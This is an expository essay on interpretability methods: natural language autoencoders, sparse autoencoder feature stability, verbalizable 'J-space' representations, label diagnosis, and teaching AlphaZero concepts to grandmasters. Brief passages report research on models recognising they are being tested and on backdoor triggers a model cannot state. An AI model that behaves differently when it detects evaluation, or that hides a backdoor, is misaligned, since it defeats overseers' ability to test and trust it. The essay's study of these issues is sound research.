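A defender could answer that the edits from "rabbit" to "mouse" changed what the model wrote, so the words must be connected to what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld accept this but credit it to the intervention. The experimenters learned what the activation did by changing it and watching the target model, and the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a wrong description that produced the same reconstruction.

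Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the texts to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, the texts indicated this awareness on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations with users who had opted in. The rate fell or stayed level when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state encoding how artificial a prompt looks would vary in the same way. The model may also use a category of its own that overlaps both "this is a test" and "this looks artificial" without matching either. In that case, the verbalizer would very probably still write "safety evaluation", because that is the closest term in its vocabulary.

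### How much a high score can leave out

The fraction of variance explained limits only the size of what an explanation missed, but even a small component can determine what a model does.

Suppose a medical model's activation has just two numbers. The first, $a$, is 7 if the text is a case history and −7 if it is a research article. The second, $b$, is 1 or −1, depending on a property that the model has learned to detect but no doctor has noticed. All four combinations are equally common. Later layers compute $0.1a + 2b$, and the model recommends a biopsy if the result is positive.

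Both numbers average 0, so the total variance is $49 + 1 = 50$, and $b$ contributes 2% of it. Suppose the verbalizer's description correctly identifies the kind of text and contains nothing else. The reconstructor recovers $a$ perfectly and sets $b$ to 0. Its average squared error is 1, so the fraction of variance explained is $1 - 1/50 = 0.98$.

| $a$ | $b$ | Real result | Real recommendation | Result from the reconstruction | Recommendation from the reconstruction |
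|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2.7 | biopsy | 0.7 | biopsy |
| 7 | −1 | −1.3 | no biopsy | 0.7 | biopsy |
| −7 | 1 | 1.3 | biopsy | −0.7 | no biopsy |
| −7 | −1 | −2.7 | no biopsy | −0.7 | no biopsy |

The reconstruction gives the right recommendation half the time, which is no better than chance. The real recommendation depends entirely on $b$, because later layers give it 20 times the weight of $a$. The score doesn't reflect this because it weights every part of the activation equally, regardless of how later layers use it. Researchers can catch such a loss by putting the reconstruction into the target and comparing outputs, as others did with GPT-4 and its sparse autoencoder, but only if their test inputs include cases where the missing part affects the output.

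The real autoencoders leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Much of this may be unimportant, but the score doesn't show how much. The score is also a poor guide to how informative the texts are. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models throughout training, yet did best on four of the five tests with known answers. Differences between the models make this result hard to interpret. The paraphrase and translation tests don't assess what was left out, since they only concern information that reached the text. A target model with many superhuman concepts would pass them easily if the verbalizer omitted all those concepts.

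### What a model can put into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information in activations may be "unverbalizable", meaning that the model can't express it in language. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model may be unable to state its own trigger even though other techniques can detect it. They don't know how much this limits their method, but say it hasn't seemed to be a barrier in their audits so far. Information that a model can't verbalize doesn't have to involve a superhuman concept, since a trigger might be a simple phrase that anyone could understand.

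How much of a model's processing is verbalizable? Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured this mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer $\ell$, they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how much the final-layer activation at token $t'$ changes when the activation at layer $\ell$ changes slightly at the same or an earlier token $t$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 sample texts to get $J_\ell$. The model has a table that turns a final activation into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Multiplying this table by $J_\ell$ gives one direction for each word. Pushing an activation along a word's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output that word now or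 later. They call the part of an activation that they can build from a few of these directions, typically no more than 25, its J-space component.

This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, yet it had a large effect on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, which carried a median of 6% to 7% of the variance, and the part outside it. They then swapped one concept for another in only one of the parts, with both kinds of swap scaled to the same strength. Swapping the part inside the J-space moved the new concept into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside, so the invented biopsy example is not far-fetched. One reason for the difference may be that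 later layers amplify directions in the J-space, by about ten times as much as random directions in the middle of the network.

The J-space component also matters for multi-step reasoning. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" makes the model represent "spider" without writing it. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

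The rest of the activation supports what Gurnee and colleagues call automatic processing. They gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines at about the right column without any number appearing in its J-space, and swapping the numbers had no effect on where it broke them. When the model was asked how long the line was, the number appeared in its J-space and it answered 46. With most of the J-space removed, the model could still classify sentiment, judge grammar and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its translation, analogies and multi-step reasoning fell well below the level of a smaller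 Claude model. Anthropic says that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does.

Natural language autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance using words, even though less than 10% is verbalizable, for two reasons. First, Gurnee and colleagues measure what the target model is itself disposed to verbalize, while a verbalizer is trained to describe the activation from outside. Second, the reconstructor can fill in a great deal that the description leaves out. If the description identifies the text as a formal chronicle with an unfinished title, the reconstructor's layers, which are copied from the target, will presumably recreate many of the grammatical features that such a text produces. An autoencoder can therefore recover much of the automatic processing without naming any of it.

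These experiments suggest that a superhuman concept could sit in the other 90% without appearing in anything the model says about itself. They don't suggest that the other 90% is full of such concepts, since people understand line lengths and Spanish grammar. An expert skill such as recognising a disease in a scan may be more like continuing a Spanish passage than like naming an author. A hopeful reading is that a model has to bring a concept into its J-space, and so close to words, before it can reason with it flexibly. But the evidence for this comes from concepts the researchers could name in advance, such as "spider" and "France", so it doesn't show what a model does with a concept that has no word. The method had trouble even with some familiar concepts. Swaps of small numbers often failed, either because the model calculates with them outside the J-space or because its concept of a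 small number doesn't line up with the number words.

The basic method can name only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". Gurnee and colleagues developed extensions for longer words and phrases, one of which works much like a natural language autoencoder but keeps its reconstructor fixed while the verbalizer learns. They expect it to make fewer false claims as a result, but with considerably worse reconstruction. Even in the layers where the basic method usually works, it sometimes produces lists of words that the researchers can't make sense of. They don't know whether these lists are noise, concepts that need more than one token, or real content that they are failing to recognise.

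## How to tell an unfamiliar concept from a failed explanation

The unreadable word lists from the J-space experiments could be noise or real content, and the same doubt applies to any feature that no label fits. In an invented example, a company uses a language model to read inspection reports on water pumps and recommend whether to replace each pump. One of the model's features fires on 200 of 10,000 archived reports that the model never trained on. A labelling model reads 40 of the 200 and proposes the label "reports that mention vibration". In a test where the feature fires on half the reports, this label predicts correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

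Any of these could explain the poor score:

- The feature mixes several meanings, such as worn bearings and overdue paperwork.
- The autoencoder has divided one concept between this feature and others along an arbitrary line.
- The 40 reports were too few, or too alike, to reveal the pattern.
- The labelling model missed a pattern that a better one would have found.
- The feature fires more or less at random.
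- The model detects a property of pumps that no person has noticed.

People who diagnose failed labels can easily overlook the possibility that a feature represents a concept people lack. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for diagnosing failed labels, which three interpretability researchers used to sort all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. The tool has five categories: features that are well explained, features whose labels miss a surface pattern (such as a shared word fragment), features whose labels miss a shared topic or tone, features that divide one concept arbitrarily between them, and "noisy activation", where the examples have no coherent pattern. An expert would probably put a concept that people lack in this last category, just as automatic filters reject features without one clear meaning. The three researchers put 43%, 45% and 46% of the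 features there.

These percentages are rough, because each expert judged only about 100 features by hand and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. One of the researchers and an AI model later put together a reference set of 233 features. Against this set, the experts' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 out of a perfect 1, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. Label scores cannot replace the experts' judgements, since a rule based on scores alone counted 58% of the noisy features as well explained.

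People also miss concepts they already know. One expert read the suggested label "missing" for a feature, found few examples that fit, and judged the explanation inadequate. After looking more closely, the expert found the pattern in paraphrases such as "citation omitted".

It therefore makes sense to try the easiest remedies first. Suppose the researcher studying the pumps gives all 200 reports to three stronger labelling models, and their best label, "vibration or noise at low load", gets 66%. A shortage of examples or a weak labeller now looks less likely to be the full explanation, and she needs different tests for the other possibilities.

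### Training the autoencoder again

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so researchers can retrain it from a different random start and see which features reappear. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, keeping the model, the data and the data order the same. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other run pointed in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Only 30% of features were shared for an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller one on Pythia 160M. Even when they compared nine runs of the Pythia autoencoder, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run.

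A feature with a good label may not reappear in another run. One feature in this study, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865. Its counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10, and its label was about characters embedded in longer words.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this more finely by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and 39% of their labels mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

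A feature that returns in nearly every run is not an accident of one random start, but a feature that doesn't return is harder to interpret. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, though few matched individually. Similarly, two people can describe the same flat field with different pairs of axes, so that neither axis in one pair has a close match in the other. To test the idea, they built artificial activations from 80 independent directions and 20 more that lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

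A superhuman concept with two or three dimensions might fail a stability test as a feature but pass it as a region. Rare concepts are also at a disadvantage, because in Paulo and Belrose's study the features that fired least often were the ones that no other run shared. A researcher who discards every unstable feature could lose the concepts that a model uses only in specialised work.

A feature that recurs across runs may still mix several meanings, since every run might make the same mixture. Larger autoencoders often replace one general feature with several specific ones, so varying the size as well can help reveal a mixture. Suppose the pump feature has a match in 9 of 10 new runs, and an autoencoder four times as large still has a single feature that fires on 188 of the 200 reports. A mixture of worn bearings and overdue paperwork would probably have split into separate features in the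 larger autoencoder.

### The same procedure on a random network

Some structure in activations comes from the text itself. A network with random weights receives a different input for "pump" than for "valve", so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on one of these words. A labelling model will describe the feature correctly, although the network has learned nothing.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues compared label scores for trained and randomised networks. They took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and randomised each in several ways, for example by replacing every weight with random noise of the same average and spread. They trained autoencoders on the activations of each network, trained or randomised, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and test labels for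 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. The fuzzing scores for trained and randomised networks were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. As a control, they removed the structure in the text by giving each word a new random input every time it occurred, and scores fell to nearly chance.

In trained networks, the variety of tokens on which a feature fired grew from layer to layer, whereas features in the randomised networks mostly fired on one token or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average label scores cannot show whether autoencoders find more in trained networks. Gerasimov and colleagues report that recurrence does show a difference. With a randomised GPT-2, labels could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

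*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related control that randomises part of the autoencoder and leaves the network unchanged. Classifiers that could use five features at a time did only 3% to 8% worse with these partly random autoencoders than with fully trained ones. This is a reason to be careful with any test that measures only whether features carry some information, since even poorly chosen features carry a lot.

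For the pump feature, the researcher would randomise the network's weights, train an autoencoder on the result, and look for a feature that fires on the same reports. If the closest one fires on 31 of the 200, and on 400 other reports that contain the word "seal", then the distinction between the 200 reports and the rest comes from something the network learned in training. She could not have found this out from her 66% label score, because labels for random networks can score as well or better.

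### Removing the feature, and checking it against the world

A network can learn a distinction and make little use of it. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable and unstable features from their reconstructions and measured how much worse GPT-2 then predicted text. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because the unstable ones fire so rarely, but removing the unstable features still hurt GPT-2's predictions much less.

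Averages like these can mislead about a single feature. If the pump feature affects only one kind of decision, removing it will barely change the model's average performance on ordinary text, so the researcher should measure the effect on the reports where it fires. She also needs a baseline, because almost any damage to an activation changes the output a little. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites earlier work in which autoencoder errors seemed to harm a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size, but the gap disappeared once researchers used a more realistic comparison, the difference between two real activations.

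Suppose the model recommends replacing the pump in 120 of the 200 reports, but in only 64 after the researcher removes the feature. Removing other features of the same strength leaves the number between 115 and 124, so the model evidently uses this feature.

The model could still be using a quirk of its training data, such as the phrasing of one inspector whose reports happened to concern bad pumps. That might count as a concept people lack, but it would not be knowledge about pumps. The researcher needs an outcome that neither the model nor a human labeller produced, like the records of writers' native languages that served as ground truth for Qwen3-8B. She can look up which pumps failed within a year, using only reports from before the company took the model's advice, since replacing a pump prevents its failure. Suppose 44 of the 200 pumps (22%) failed, compared with 18 of 200 (9%) whose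 reports do not activate the feature but match on age, type and mention of vibration. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. The matching is needed because a feature that only detected old pumps would also predict failure.

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) also use an outcome, but they look for signs of a missing concept in the relations between familiar ones. They imagine a flat-Earther who tracks the distances to the North and South Poles and expects one to rise as the other falls. But a traveller who goes down into the ocean gets closer to both. This contradiction shows that the flat-Earther is missing a concept, in this case depth.

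To apply this to a model, the researchers take two familiar concepts $r$ and $l$ and a feature $j$ from an autoencoder, and measure how similar their directions are. They call the three frustrated if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj})$$

where $Z_{rl}$ is the similarity between the two familiar concepts, and $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ are the similarities of each to the feature. If the familiar concepts oppose each other, with a similarity of −0.6, but the feature aligns with both, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.4, the product is +0.2 and the signs clash. The measure counts only directions that affect the prediction of the outcome, mainly in cases where the prediction is close to undecided. An ordinary cosine similarity, which ignores the outcome, failed to detect the contradiction in simulations of the flat-Earth example and in 600 artificial datasets.

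Parisini and colleagues also tried two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in headlines and telling gulls from terns in photographs. For each task, they trained one model that had to base its predictions on two human concepts and another that could also use a third. Frustration between the first two concepts was lower when the model had the third, with a p-value of 0.0488 on both tasks. This is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and the ten comparisons behind it reused much of the same data. The third concept was also a familiar one in each task, such as the intensity of a headline's sentiment, which the researchers chose because it contradicted the other two. The experiments show that the measure can detect when a model lacks a concept that people already have. It might also detect when a model lacks a concept that people don't have, but it would not identify that concept.

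### Structure in the remainder

An autoencoder's reconstruction error is far from random, so a feature may have a poor label because the autoencoder left part of its concept in the error. Engels and colleagues studied autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models by fitting a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation. They fitted the map on 150,000 activations and checked it on 97,000 others. Depending on the autoencoder, it explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, and a similar map predicting only the error's size explained 70% to 95% of the variance in size. Larger autoencoders also had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

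The part of the error that the table predicts gets smaller as autoencoders grow, so it probably contains features that a larger one would learn. In the middle layers, the unpredicted part stayed about the same size across autoencoders of very different sizes that kept a similar number of features on at a time. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the two parts separately, the one for the unpredicted part left more variance unexplained (59% against 54%), and its features were about five points harder to label. Yet each part affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

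Some of what a model uses may therefore not be a sum of a few directions, the form autoencoders are built to find. A superhuman concept could be among the parts that don't fit this form, and a larger list of features would not reveal it. But the unpredictable part could also contain errors that the autoencoder introduces, and these experiments do not separate those errors from what the model uses.

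The researcher can test whether the autoencoder's error on her 200 reports still helps predict which pumps failed. Suppose she trains a classifier on the error alone, using other reports. On her 200 reports, it ranks a pump that failed above one of similar age and type that survived in 70% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The feature then captures only part of what the network has learned about failing pumps, and even a perfect label for the feature would describe only that part. The autoencoder may have split one concept between the feature and the error, which would help to explain why no label fits.

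At this point noise and an unlucky training run are very unlikely, and a mixture is less likely than it was. She still can't conclude that no human has the concept, because an experienced mechanic might read the 200 reports and recognise a failing bearing that inspectors describe in a dozen ways, as with "citation omitted". She needs to show the reports to the best mechanics she can find, much as the chess study first filtered AlphaZero's concepts for novelty and teachability.

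### Labels that fit almost everywhere

All of these tests begin with a label that does badly. They do not help when a feature has a label that looks right, like the sentiment neuron's, but departs from it only on unusual inputs. Such a feature would recur, be absent from a random network, affect the model's output and predict real outcomes, just as a feature for the human concept would.

One expert using *DECODE* found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", including "station", "static" and "Stanford", and a second feature that fired on "state". Each feature's label was accurate for its own examples. The expert had to read the two sets of examples side by side to see that the first feature arbitrarily excluded "state".

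To see why scores miss such cases, take a second invented feature, labelled "reports that mention corrosion". Reports from ordinary plants make up 999 in every 1,000, and there the label predicts the feature correctly 99% of the time. The other 1 in 1,000 comes from desalination plants, where salt water leads almost every report to mention corrosion. The feature fires on only half of these, because it detects something narrower that usually accompanies corrosion at ordinary plants. The expected score is

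$$0.999 \times 0.99 + 0.001 \times 0.50 \approx 0.9895$$

If the feature matched the human concept everywhere, with the same 1% error rate, the score would be 0.99. Nobody could notice a difference of 0.05 percentage points without knowing in advance what a perfect match should score.

| Reports in the test | Expected number from desalination plants | Expected score | Range that would contain the score 95% of the time |
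|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from the usual source | 1 | 98.95% | 98.3% to 99.6% |
| 100,000 from the usual source | 100 | 98.95% | 98.89% to 99.01% |
| 10,000,000 from the usual source | 10,000 | 98.95% | 98.94% to 98.96% |
| 200 from desalination plants only | 200 | 50% | 43% to 57% |

A larger test from the same source gives a more precise estimate of the same reassuring number, because the unusual reports hardly affect the total. Among 100,000 reports, about 1,049 predictions would be wrong, but only 50 of those would involve desalination plants, and they would look like the other mistakes. If the source contained no such reports, even an infinitely large sample would not help. Just 20 reports from desalination plants would be enough, since about 10 predictions would be wrong, whereas a true match would usually produce no errors in a sample of that size.

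Published scores depend on the choice of test passages in the same way. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports significantly lower scores for randomly chosen passages than for a mixture that includes the passages on which a feature fires most strongly.

In practice, the researcher doesn't know in advance to look at desalination plants. She can sort the wrong predictions by plant, date and author and look for groups with a high error rate. This would reveal the problem in the test of 100,000 reports if she had a record of where each report came from. She can also test the label on reports from other companies or in other languages. Comparing features that point in similar directions, as the expert did with "sta" and "state", may show where one stops activating and another starts. She can also write her own test reports, as the labelling agents do,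 by changing one detail of a real report at a time.

Each of these methods also needs someone to judge whether the human concept applies to the unusual input. This is easy for corrosion, because anyone can check whether a report mentions it. But suppose the label is "the writer is being deceptive" and the unusual inputs are sales pitches written by one AI system for another. People may disagree about which pitches are deceptive, so when the feature doesn't match the label, it may be unclear whether the model has a different concept or people have never settled what counts as deception.

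## Finding a superhuman concept and teaching it to people

The researcher with the unexplained pump feature still had to show her 200 reports to good mechanics and find out whether they could see the pattern. The closest real example of this step comes from chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) used probes to find many familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) looked for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

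### From AlphaZero's choices to a direction

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. The search uses these numbers to explore sequences of moves, called lines, and ends with one preferred line and many lower-rated ones. Schut and colleagues assume that one or more concepts explain the preference. For example, the preferred line might make the player's pieces more active or avoid losing a piece. Schut and colleagues discard pairs of lines with nearly equal ratings because AlphaZero may have chosen between them arbitrarily.

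For each remaining case, they look for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that separates the two lines:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation at step $t$ of the preferred line, $z_t^{-}$ is the activation at the same step of a rejected line, and $T$ is the length of the line. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of the numbers in $v$, sets most of them to zero, much like the sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder. (A list of nothing but zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so a working version has to demand some gap between the two sides.)

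Suppose an activation had only two numbers. The preferred line gives (5, 3) and then (6, 2), while the rejected line gives (3, 2) and then (4, 3). The first number is 2 higher in the preferred line at both steps, and the second is 1 higher and then 1 lower. If the required gap is 1, the smallest solution is $v = (0.5, 0)$, which has a zero for the second number because that number doesn't help to separate the lines.

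One of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 numbers, so a huge number of directions would fit a single pair of lines. They therefore add rejected lines that branch off from the preferred one after the first move, the second move and so on. Each rejected line adds inequalities, which make it less likely that the direction found fits by accident or mixes several concepts.

This procedure needs no human-labeled positions because AlphaZero's preferences provide all the supervision. The main human assumptions are that a concept corresponds to a direction and that a single concept explains a whole line. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that both could be wrong, since some concepts may have a more complicated form and a plan may rest on several concepts.

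They also chose positions where they expected to find something advanced. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, which rates playing strength, and kept positions where the two disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one, so these positions probably involve things AlphaZero learned late in training.

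### Filtering the candidates

Most candidate directions were useless for teaching. Some represented concepts that players already know, and others applied to a single position. To remove them, Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each concept. They collected prototypes, meaning positions in which the same direction separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. The student was the latest saved version from AlphaZero's training that agreed with the finished network about the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

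They then trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, and tested it on the others. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student learned the concept faster from the prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of them, it reached a level that would have taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. Training on the prototypes also improved its moves in random positions more than training on random positions did. So part of the gain may come from prototypes being unusually instructive positions, whatever concept they share.

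The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from human grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions needed to describe the activations. In the two layers they went on to use, human games needed 7,857 and 6,544 directions, while AlphaZero's needed 8,269 and 6,771. In other late layers the numbers were nearly or exactly equal. They scored each candidate by how much better the AlphaZero directions could rebuild it:

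$$\text{novelty}_k = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

The $u_i^{h}$ are directions from human games, the $u_i^{a}$ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and $k$ is the number of directions allowed. If 100 human directions leave an error of 0.30 and 100 AlphaZero directions leave 0.22, the novelty score is 0.08. A candidate needed a positive novelty score for every $k$ tested, and 27.1% of those that had survived the first filter failed. About 17 of 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

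The novelty score is based on games, so it doesn't measure what players know. A concept could be rare in human games because the positions that call for it seldom arise, even if every grandmaster would recognise it. Schut and colleagues concede that judging novelty is partly subjective, because any new concept will resemble known ones such as sacrifice or long-term weakness. Better evidence that these concepts were new came later, when world-class players looked at the positions and mostly didn't find AlphaZero's move.

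### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each studied three or four concepts through chess puzzles, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

In the first phase, the grandmasters tried to find the best continuation in each position. In the second, the unscored teaching phase, they saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases and never told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

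| Grandmaster | Concepts | Correct before the lessons | Correct after the lessons | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All | 13 | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The paper reports a 6% gain for the fourth grandmaster, which would fit 7 correct answers out of 16 but not out of 15.

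All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score nearly doubled. But the first, who started at zero, accounts for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers. Without that player, the score rose from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, which is still a respectable gain. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the result for each concept comes from only one player.

The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average is right, since 11 more puzzles over 13 concepts is 0.85, but the standard error seems too small. By the usual formula, any set of whole-number changes that fits the published counts gives a standard error of at least 0.32. With 0.32, the average gain would still be more than two and a half standard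 errors above zero, but the true standard error could be larger. A cruder calculation uses only the ten concepts where scores changed. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten would improve about 5% of the time. The gain is probably real, but it's less certain than the published error suggests.

It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. After seeing a dozen surprising answers, a strong player might just start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for non-obvious ideas all the time, so the lessons should prime them less than they would prime weaker players. This is plausible, but a control would have been better evidence. The experiment with the network student included one, which used lessons from random AlphaZero positions, but the grandmaster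 study had no equivalent. The grandmasters also weren't tested again later, so nobody knows whether their gains lasted a month or affected their tournament games.

### What a lesson without words can teach

One concept shows why the researchers used puzzles. They best describe it as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, often to place the player's own pieces better. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move that follows general principles. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3.

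The pawn move weakens the area around Black's king, which justifies what looks like a detour. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, trading 9 points of material for 6 by the usual count. The resulting position is better for White with Black's pawn on h6, but lost for White without it.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king. The grandmaster missed this too, and later called the plan "not natural". After the lessons, the player who studied this concept scored 2 of 4, up from 0 of 4.

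Schut and colleagues admit that it's not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They measured how the concept relates to familiar ones that people had already labelled, and found links to White's space, meaning the territory White controls, and to recapturing pieces. These links give a rough idea of the concept, but nobody could find AlphaZero's move from the words "space" and "recapture". If the grandmaster did learn the concept, then a person can learn to use a concept without a definition, as people do with musical styles or the faces of relatives.

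Schut and colleagues suspect that strong players struggle less with the individual ideas, which they already know, than with when to apply them. Players learn early to protect material and keep the king safe, but humans never taught AlphaZero these habits. The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues also describes a concept that clashed with players' usual priorities and that the lessons failed to teach. Unfamiliar concepts that contradict a field's rules of thumb may therefore be harder to teach to its experts than the average gain suggests.

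The researchers also taught only concepts that a network had already learned from a few examples, so the eight gains out of 13 are weak evidence of what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut's (2025) doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, which includes the chess work, describes four stages: deciding what an explanation should achieve, locating a concept in the model, checking that it influences the model's behaviour, and translating it into a form people can use. For the last stage, the chess study used puzzles instead of words. That works when experts can spend hours looking at examples, but they can't easily discuss a concept that has no name.

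Hewitt and colleagues propose naming such concepts by training invented words, like the one that made Gemma answer in a single sentence. Training rewards the model for preferring answers that have the property being named over answers that don't. Training changes only the new word, so the model's output stays the same whenever that word is absent.

The property can come from a person or from the model itself. For example, researchers could ask a model to rate thousands of answers for quality and use the ratings to train a new word. The word would stand for whatever the model rates as good, which may differ from what people mean by "good". A person could use the word to ask the model for answers with more or less of the property, and could also ask the model what the word means.

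*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* tested new words for flattery, incorrect answers, text length, and more complex concepts from the AxBench benchmark. The words controlled these properties, and the method could train words for several concepts at once. The researchers also asked the model to explain its new words, and checked the explanations by plug-in evaluation, which replaces the word in the prompt with its explanation.

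This is a useful check on whether an explanation works for the model, but it doesn't show whether the explanation works for a person. The model explained its word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers...", which would lead a person to expect vague or broken replies. But "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is complete, coherent and meaningful, and it is also incorrect. Putting the explanation into a prompt might well make the model give wrong answers, while a person who used it to sort answers into correct and incorrect would miss fluent mistakes like this one.

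Words such as "lack", which the model treated as a synonym for answering in one sentence, are an extreme case of this problem. They score well because they have the right effect on the model, but they would mislead anyone who took them literally. Plug-in evaluation therefore can't replace a test with human learners. People also already understood most of the properties in these experiments, so the results are good evidence that a new word can communicate a concept to a model, but weak evidence that it can help people learn an unknown concept from one.

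### Learning by dialogue

Schut and colleagues also suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero would reply. In their lessons, the grandmasters could only study AlphaZero's lines, so a player who wanted to know why the bishop shouldn't go straight to e3 had to work it out alone. The grandmasters also had a fixed amount of time, and more time might have led to deeper insights.

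*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea much further. In agentic interpretability, a language model helps a person understand the model itself over a long conversation. It keeps track of what the person knows and where they seem confused, and it offers explanations without waiting for the right question. In the paper's chess example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and then choose puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone.

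Kim and colleagues propose this method without reporting an experiment, and they discuss several reasons it might fail. Models often can't explain their own behaviour, just as fluent speakers of a language usually can't state its grammar. Kim and colleagues hope that the person's questions would help both sides discover the answer. Every conversation also goes differently, so another team can't repeat one exactly. A written summary would give others something to check, but it would leave out much of the exchange that produced the understanding.

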